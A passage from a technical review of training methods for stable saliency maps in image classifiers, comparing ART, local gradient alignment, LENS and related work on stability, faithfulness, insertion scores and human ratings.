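The combined loss scores highest after the attack because it started with the highest score. Its score drops more than that of the network with no penalty, and almost twice as much as ART's. Under random noise, however, the combined loss gave more stable gradient maps than ART. ART's search for damaging inputs may have helped against the attack, although a drop in insertion score is only an indirect measure of how far a map has moved. The search also slowed training. Joo and colleagues measured ART's training time on LeNet as 31 times that of ordinary training, compared with 2.75 times for their own loss. That is a much larger ratio than the ratio of gradient passes per update, where ART needs 17 and their loss needs 4.

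The combined loss does better in the larger networks. It reduces the drop from 9.1 points to 4.5 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, but only from 10.0 to 8.2 on ImageNet-100. ART needs so much computation that Joo and colleagues didn't train it on either dataset. Measuring Kendall's correlation after an untargeted attack at 8/255 would make their results easier to compare with those of other papers.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

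Most attacks on saliency maps follow gradients. A network can therefore score well on stability either because its maps are stable or because its gradients point in directions that don't help the attacker. Researchers who study attacks on predictions call the second case gradient masking.

Attacks are especially likely to overestimate the stability of saliency maps because they usually use a softplus copy of the network. ART's alignment loss is also computed on such a copy, with $\beta = 50$, so it smooths the copy's maps, while those of the ReLU classifier can still change abruptly. An attack that relies on the copy may miss these changes.

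For example, suppose the input to one unit is 0.2, so a small perturbation could switch the unit off. At this input, the second derivative of softplus is only about 0.002 for $\beta = 50$, compared with 1.05 for $\beta = 10$. The attack uses only the sign of each pixel's derivative, so even a very small contribution from this unit is enough if no other unit outweighs it. In a network with thousands of units, those closer to their kinks can outweigh it. An attack with a smaller $\beta$ might then do much more damage.

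Joo and colleagues' networks avoid this mismatch because they use softplus with $\beta = 3$ in both training and testing. An attacker can differentiate the networks' saliency maps exactly, but could still get stuck before finding the worst perturbation.

Singh and colleagues checked ART for gradient masking, but only in attacks on the prediction. Raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 500 lowered ART's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 37.6% to 37.2%. Accuracy was 44.7% under SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope from randomly perturbed images instead of using gradients. It was 88.5% under perturbations computed on the ordinary network and 72.7% under those computed on the adversarially trained one. If ART's gradients were misleading, the gradient-free or transferred attacks would probably do more damage than PGD, but both did less.

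These results are good evidence that ART's accuracy under attack is genuine. They don't show whether its maps are stable, because an attack on the prediction needs only first derivatives, which ReLU networks provide. The attacks on maps by Wang and Kong and by Chen and colleagues also follow gradients, so they don't settle the question either.

The same checks would work for maps. SPSA can maximise any measure of difference between two maps, and an evaluator can try perturbed images from one network on another. They can also repeat the attack with several values of $\beta$ and add steps until the result stops changing. Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size takes little compute, and the attack has failed if it does less damage than the noise.

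### Scores that move to a neighbouring pixel

Kamath and colleagues argue that top-k overlap and rank correlations exaggerate the fragility of image saliency maps. If the top pixels form a line one pixel wide and the line shifts sideways by one pixel, the top-k overlap is zero, but a viewer would hardly notice the change.

Their alternative, LENS, allows for small shifts. A top-k pixel in one map counts as preserved if the other map has a top-k pixel within $w$ rows and columns of it, so $w = 1$ gives a 3 × 3 window. For rank correlations, they replace each score with the average over its window before comparing the maps.

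When IG maps of ordinary networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were attacked with $k = 100$, the strict overlap between the original and attacked top pixels was about 40%, but more than 90% of the original top pixels had a top pixel of the attacked map in their 3 × 3 window. For one photograph from Flower, the strict overlap was 14%, and the score rose to 37% with a 3 × 3 window and 62% with a 5 × 5 window.

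Part of this increase from 40% to 90% is due to chance. If the attack scattered the top 100 pixels at random over a 784-pixel image, the strict overlap would average 13%, but a 3 × 3 window would still contain at least one of them about 71% of the time. Measured as a share of the distance between chance and a perfect score, the increase is smaller, from about 0.3 to 0.7, but it still supports the argument that many of the displaced pixels moved only a short way.

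The correction matters more for large windows. In the ImageNet test with random changes, a 7 × 7 window raises the score for the ordinary network's IG maps from 26% to 71%. For 1,000 pixels scattered over a 224 × 224 image, chance alone would give about 63%. Real top pixels cluster, which lowers the chance level, but a score of 71% still does not show that the map is mostly stable.

Kamath and colleagues also propose spreading out the top pixels by excluding the neighbourhood of each pixel already chosen. With a 5 × 5 window, this raises the score for the Flower photograph to 93%. But the method picks 1,000 pixels, and 676 evenly spaced 5 × 5 windows would cover the whole 128 × 128 image, so two unrelated maps could score nearly as high.

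A survey supports the proposal less than it seems to. Participants saw the maps of an original and a perturbed Flower image, and 70% of their answers agreed with LENS rather than with top-k overlap. Three answers counted for LENS: the maps were the same, they were different but both relatable to the image, or the perturbed map was better. Only a preference for the original map counted for top-k overlap. If participants had chosen among these four answers at random, about 75% of their answers would have agreed with LENS.

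The LENS scores also come from an attack that targets strict top-k overlap. Kamath and colleagues tried attacking LENS directly, but this did less damage on both measures, and they conclude that attacking LENS needs new ideas. Until someone finds a stronger attack, a high LENS score may overstate stability, as the 81% overlap on ADHD did. That overlap fell to 45.5% when the attack targeted the ranking.

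Strict measures remain necessary for data in which features have no meaningful neighbours. In a table of loan applicants, moving a high score from income to race is a large change, even if the columns are adjacent. Allowing for small shifts is also a problem in small images, because one pixel in a 28-pixel-wide MNIST digit corresponds to eight pixels in a 224-pixel-wide photograph and can be the difference between a stroke and the gap beside it. Strict overlap also has a simple chance level, $k/d$, and doesn't require choosing a window size.

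The choice of measure can change which training method looks best, but it doesn't always. On Flower, adversarial training and IG-SUM-NORM both give more stable IG maps than ordinary training, with or without a 3 × 3 window. On ImageNet, however, the adversarially trained network's IG maps are seven points behind on strict overlap but two points ahead with a 7 × 7 window. For images, it therefore makes sense to report both strict overlap and LENS with a small window, along with the chance level for each.

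## Whether stabilised maps still describe the model

Stability scores do not measure faithfulness, which is whether the features with high scores are the ones the model's output depends on. A map that gave every photograph the same fixed pattern of scores would pass any stability test, because no attack could change it, but it would contain no information about the model. The concern is greatest for ART, which trains the gradient to resemble the image and might achieve that resemblance regardless of which pixels the network uses to decide.

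Training can make a model's input gradients stop reflecting how it makes decisions. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) added a loss term that pushed the input gradients of image classifiers toward an arbitrary patch of pixels in the top left corner. The classifiers were as accurate as ordinarily trained ones, but their gradient maps did much worse on a test that perturbs pixels according to their scores. Maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, also became uninterpretable.

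### Same probabilities, different maps

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, explain why this is possible. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit changes every logit's gradient without changing any probability.

Two networks, A and B, each choose between two classes for an image with one bright and one black pixel, $x = (1, 0)$. Network B is network A with $0.1x_1 - x_2$ added to both logits.

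| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the true class | $1 + x_2$ | $1 + 0.1x_1$ |
| Logit of the other class | $-x_2$ | $0.1x_1 - 2x_2$ |
| Difference between the logits | $1 + 2x_2$ | $1 + 2x_2$ |
| Gradient map of the true class | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0) |
| Cosine of the map with the image | 0 | 1 |
| ART's triplet loss | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The two networks give the same probabilities for every input, and these depend only on the black pixel. Network A's map assigns the whole score to that pixel, while network B's map assigns it to the bright one. Both networks are linear, so neither map can change under attack. ART's loss is nevertheless lower for network B, whose map highlights a pixel that doesn't affect the decision.

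The cosine term in local gradient alignment has a similar loophole. If the gradients at two nearby points are $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$, their cosine is 0.96. Adding $100x_1$ to every logit turns them into $(103, 4)$ and $(104, 3)$, and the cosine rises above 0.9999. The loss's Euclidean term doesn't prevent this, because the added 100 cancels when we subtract one gradient from the other. The classification loss doesn't either, because the probabilities stay the same. A term shared by all the logits could produce the edge-highlighting maps that Joo and colleagues got from a heavily weighted cosine term, but so could other changes to the network.

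A real network can create a shared term by adding the same numbers to every class's weights in its last layer. It is not known whether training with ART or local gradient alignment does this, but one could easily check by comparing each logit's map with the map of the difference between the top two logits, where shared terms cancel. Shared terms also have no effect on gradients of the probabilities, as *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out. R2ET uses gradients of a probability, so a shared term can't stabilise its maps.

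Loss gradients can also mislead when the loss contains a tiny, rapid ripple, such as the $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ term that Srinivas and Fleuret consider. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10. Stabilising the map helps here because the ripple's second derivative reaches 100,000, so a Hessian penalty would remove it. The gradient would then describe the function over a wider neighbourhood. A Hessian penalty doesn't affect a linear shared term, which has no curvature.

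### What a true gradient guarantees

A natural reply to the worry is that these losses change the network itself and leave the map unedited, so the gradient is still the exact rate at which the retrained network's output changes with each pixel.

A stabilised map can still describe the model correctly when the stability loss has changed the model itself. Suppose two pixels have equal values in every training image. A network with the score $x_1$ and a network with the score $x_2$ make the same predictions on the data, but their gradient maps are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Changing pixel 1 alone changes only the first network's score, so the maps reflect a real difference between the networks. If a stability loss moves training from one network to the other, the new map correctly describes the new network.

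The reply doesn't help with network B. Its gradient correctly describes the logit, but the logit's response to the bright pixel has no effect on the decision. A true gradient also describes only the effect of small input changes, and saturation can make it zero for a feature whose removal would reverse the prediction.

Retraining also changes which model the map explains. A stable map of a retrained classifier may mislead a hospital that wants to know what its existing classifier relies on. R2ET trained from random weights is an extreme case, because it builds on early feature rankings that are largely accidental, so the final map could accurately describe a network that relies on arbitrary features.

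### Finding birds with gradient maps

Singh and colleagues tested whether ART's maps show where the object is in a photograph. They used 5,794 bird pictures from CUB-200, which come with hand-drawn boxes around the birds. They converted each gradient map to greyscale, smoothed it with a 3 × 3 filter and fitted a box to the high scores. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box was at least half the area that the two boxes covered together. They also fitted boxes to class activation maps (CAM), which combine the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer.

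| Network | Training | Correct boxes, gradient map | Correct boxes, CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 50.2% | 60.4% |
| | AT | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| | ART | 82.7% | 58.9% |
| VGG | Ordinary | 72.5% | 48.8% |
| | ART | 76.5% | 52.9% |

ART's gain of more than 32 points with the ResNet-50 is specific to gradient maps. With CAM, the ART-trained network does slightly worse than the ordinarily trained one. If ART had made the network rely more on the whole bird, the CAM boxes should probably have improved too. With the VGG network, both kinds of map improve, but only by about four points. ART's maps are also the best at outlining flowers. The network classifies the flower correctly and its IG map gives an acceptable outline for 60% of images, compared with 34% for ordinary training and 42% for adversarial training.

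A map can localise an object well without showing what the classifier relies on. If a classifier recognises gulls by the water behind them, a faithful map highlights the water and fails the box test. A map that outlines the gull would pass, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the classifier would fail on a gull in a car park. This is a particular problem for ART because the gradient is trained to match an image that already contains the bird's outline. Fitting boxes to the photographs themselves, with the same smoothing, would show how much of the result requires a network. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found a mismatch in practice, with some methods localising objects poorly even though removing the pixels they ranked highest quickly changed the prediction.

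Other stable maps don't look like the object. In a 2022 workshop paper, *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations*, Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian asked ten people about maps from a network trained with IG-SUM-NORM. All ten said the maps were not aligned with the object. The maps were sparse and mostly black, and Gali and colleagues infer from this that the network's first and second derivatives had both shrunk almost to zero. Small gradients alone wouldn't make a map look black if the software rescales it for display, but a few very high scores would make the rest of the map look black.

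One proposal is to multiply each stability score by the map's agreement with a reference map from an adversarially trained network. On Fashion-MNIST, this lowers the top-k score from 39% to 5% for ordinary training and from 72% to 51% for IG-SUM-NORM. Adversarial training stays at 46% because its own maps are the reference. The combined score penalises a constant map, but because it measures resemblance to another network's maps, it would also penalise a faithful map of a network that relies on different features.

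### Insertion scores depend on the network too

The insertion test comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it records how the network responds as pixels return in order of saliency. The table shows Joo and colleagues' scores for ordinary training and, after the arrow, for their combined loss.

| Network | Gradient | Input × gradient | Guided backprop. | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 35.5 → 43.3 | 43.1 → 50.5 | 51.0 → 61.4 | 56.6 → 60.3 |
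| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 40.8 → 53.4 | 47.7 → 58.7 | 60.1 → 66.1 | 64.5 → 70.8 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 39.8 → 45.2 | 44.7 → 49.0 | 49.1 → 49.0 | 50.1 → 50.9 |

Gradient maps improve for all three networks. Joo and colleagues chose their settings for stability, not insertion score, so tuning for insertion doesn't explain the gains. These results count against the worry that local gradient alignment makes maps stable by making them uninformative.

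Each map is tested on its own network, so the comparison still mixes the quality of the map with the network's tolerance for missing pixels. A more tolerant network gets a higher score for any order of insertion. On CIFAR-10, all four kinds of map improve, including two that the loss doesn't train directly, so part of the gain may come from this tolerance. On ImageNet-100, guided backpropagation and LRP hardly change while gradient maps gain 5.4 points, which suggests that the order of the pixels did improve. Inserting pixels in random order would measure each network's tolerance directly.

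ART raised the score of LeNet's gradient maps by only 2.4 points, compared with 7.8 for the combined loss. ART raised the score of the guided backpropagation maps by 6.7 points. ART's gradient maps improved least on this test, although its loss acts on those maps.

Even with the combined loss, gradient maps score lower than LRP maps from the ordinary network, for example 45.2 against 50.1 on ImageNet-100. Someone who only wants a high insertion score would gain more from switching to LRP than from retraining.

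Srinivas and Fleuret controlled for tolerance by testing different maps on the same network. They trained four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. One was trained in the ordinary way and another with a penalty on the gradient's length. The third used score matching, which trains the logits to model how probable each image is, and the fourth was trained to do the reverse. They replaced each map's lowest-scoring pixels with the image's mean value and measured how well the ordinary network classified the resulting images. Gradients from the length-penalised and score-matched networks identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients.

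This result is useful to anyone who needs a map, but it weakens pixel tests as evidence of faithfulness. A map can score well when tested on a network that wasn't used to produce it, presumably because it highlights pixels that help any classifier. A high score therefore doesn't show that the map captures what is specific to one model, such as a reliance on water in the background.

One can also stabilise the map afterward, without changing the network. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) did this for three kinds of map, with a small loss of faithfulness by the standard measures. Two of them became slightly worse on both insertion and deletion (which removes the highest-scored pixels first), while the third improved on insertion but got worse on deletion. All three did much better on the paper's own robust versions of these tests.

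### Adversarial training with smoother feature maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured stability, faithfulness and human opinion on the same networks. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing block after the network's first block. The smoothing block blurs each feature map with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the original maps:

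$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\big).$$

Since the original maps $A$ also pass through unblurred, the block strengthens coarse patterns relative to fine ones but can't remove the fine ones.

Their theoretical argument uses a single-layer network, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. Its gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and they prove that a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by at most $\max|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|\delta\|$. This gradient always lies along $w$, so as long as $H'$ stays positive, a perturbation changes only the gradient's length and not the ranking of the features. The argument therefore doesn't explain why rankings become unstable in deep networks.

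In the experiments, they measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the score. For stability on the input side, they added noise to the image and measured how similar the two maps looked. For stability on the output side, they used relative output stability (ROS), where lower is better:

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\, \epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

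Here $\phi$ is the map, $z$ is the vector of logits, and $x'$ is a nearby image with the same predicted class. The idea is that a map should change only about as much as the output does. The faithfulness measure is ROAD, which replaces the highest-scored pixels with noisy values interpolated from their neighbours and records how far performance falls. A larger fall means a more faithful map. The table gives the results for gradient maps.

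| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Gini | ROS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | AT | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | AT + smoothing | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | AT | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | AT + smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
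| | AT | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | AT + smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable under noise on all three datasets, and smoothing made them even more stable. But adversarial training worsened ROS in every case, for both gradient and IG maps. Smoothing partly reversed this, but ROS remained worse than with ordinary training, except possibly for IG on CIFAR-10. There, the paper gives the smoothed network's ROS as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, compared with 4.25 for ordinary training.

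The formula for ROS may exaggerate this trade-off. Suppose a nearby image changes the ordinary network's map by 10, in relative terms, and its logits by 5, so that ROS is 2. If adversarial training reduces the change in the map to 6 and the change in the logits to 1, ROS rises to 6 even though the map is steadier. ROS also divides each pixel's change by its original score, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a rise from 1 to 2. Sparse maps have many scores near zero. Adversarial training could therefore worsen ROS by steadying the logits and making the maps sparser.

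The ROAD results show no sign that adversarial training makes gradient maps less faithful in general. Smoothing raises the score of gradient maps on all three datasets, but lowers that of IG maps from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.40 to 0.38 on Imagenette. As with insertion, each map is tested on its own network, so differences in how the networks respond to missing pixels affect the comparison. The loss in accuracy is large. On Imagenette, adversarial training reduced accuracy by more than 25 points with a perturbation limit of only 1/255, and smoothing reduced it by another four.

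Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps for 20 images, half from Fashion-MNIST and half from CIFAR-10. The students didn't know which network had produced each map. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the map gave enough information to understand the decision and that it made them trust the classification.

| Training | Sufficient information | Trust |
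|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| AT | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| AT + smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 |

In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of participants found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the map from plain adversarial training, and 15% chose the map from ordinary training. Most of the increase in trust came from adversarial training, and smoothing added only 0.06.

The students could judge whether a map looked sensible, but they could not tell what the network had used. They also placed more trust in networks that were about ten points less accurate on clean images. If a clean-looking map hides the network's reliance on the background, higher trust is harmful. A better study would ask people to predict from the map how the network will respond when part of the image changes, then check their predictions.

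### Testing consistency under image flips

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* avoids gradient maps because two of them can agree even when the decisions rely on different parts of the image. It applies its ranking loss to LIMA, a greedy search that adds regions to a black image one at a time and measures the network's output after each. The following results are for image transformers on ImageNet-100. Stability is the overlap between the regions selected before and after a flip, and lower deletion scores are better. GC and CGC are earlier methods that train for consistent gradient-based maps.

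| Network | Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Baseline | 93.6% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| | GC | 91.9% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| | CGC | 92.6% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| | Region search | 93.3% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |
| ViT-L/16 | Baseline | 92.2% | 0.15 | 0.431 | 0.140 |
| | Region search | 91.9% | 0.23 | 0.549 | 0.021 |

The improvements are large, and accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. However, LIMA also chooses the regions for the insertion and deletion tests, and the training loss directly rewards a high class score from a few regions. The results show that the network learned to recognise images from fewer regions, which is a real change in its behaviour, but not that other maps of the network became more faithful. Maps from Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method, located objects about as well as before on ViT-B/16.

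GC and CGC both train for consistency, but neither made the search-based maps more stable, and CGC more than doubled the deletion score on ViT-B/16. Consistency in one kind of map evidently doesn't guarantee that the network relies on the same regions. The insertion and deletion tests don't cover R2ET, but the paper fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 with it on the full ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 77.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 82.2%.

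In one of the paper's ablations, localisation was good but faithfulness was poor. When the search used only two of its three scoring terms, the selected region overlapped the annotated object in 92% of images, the highest rate of any version, but its insertion score was 0.21, less than half the baseline's. The region covered 81% of the image on average, so it was very likely to overlap the object.
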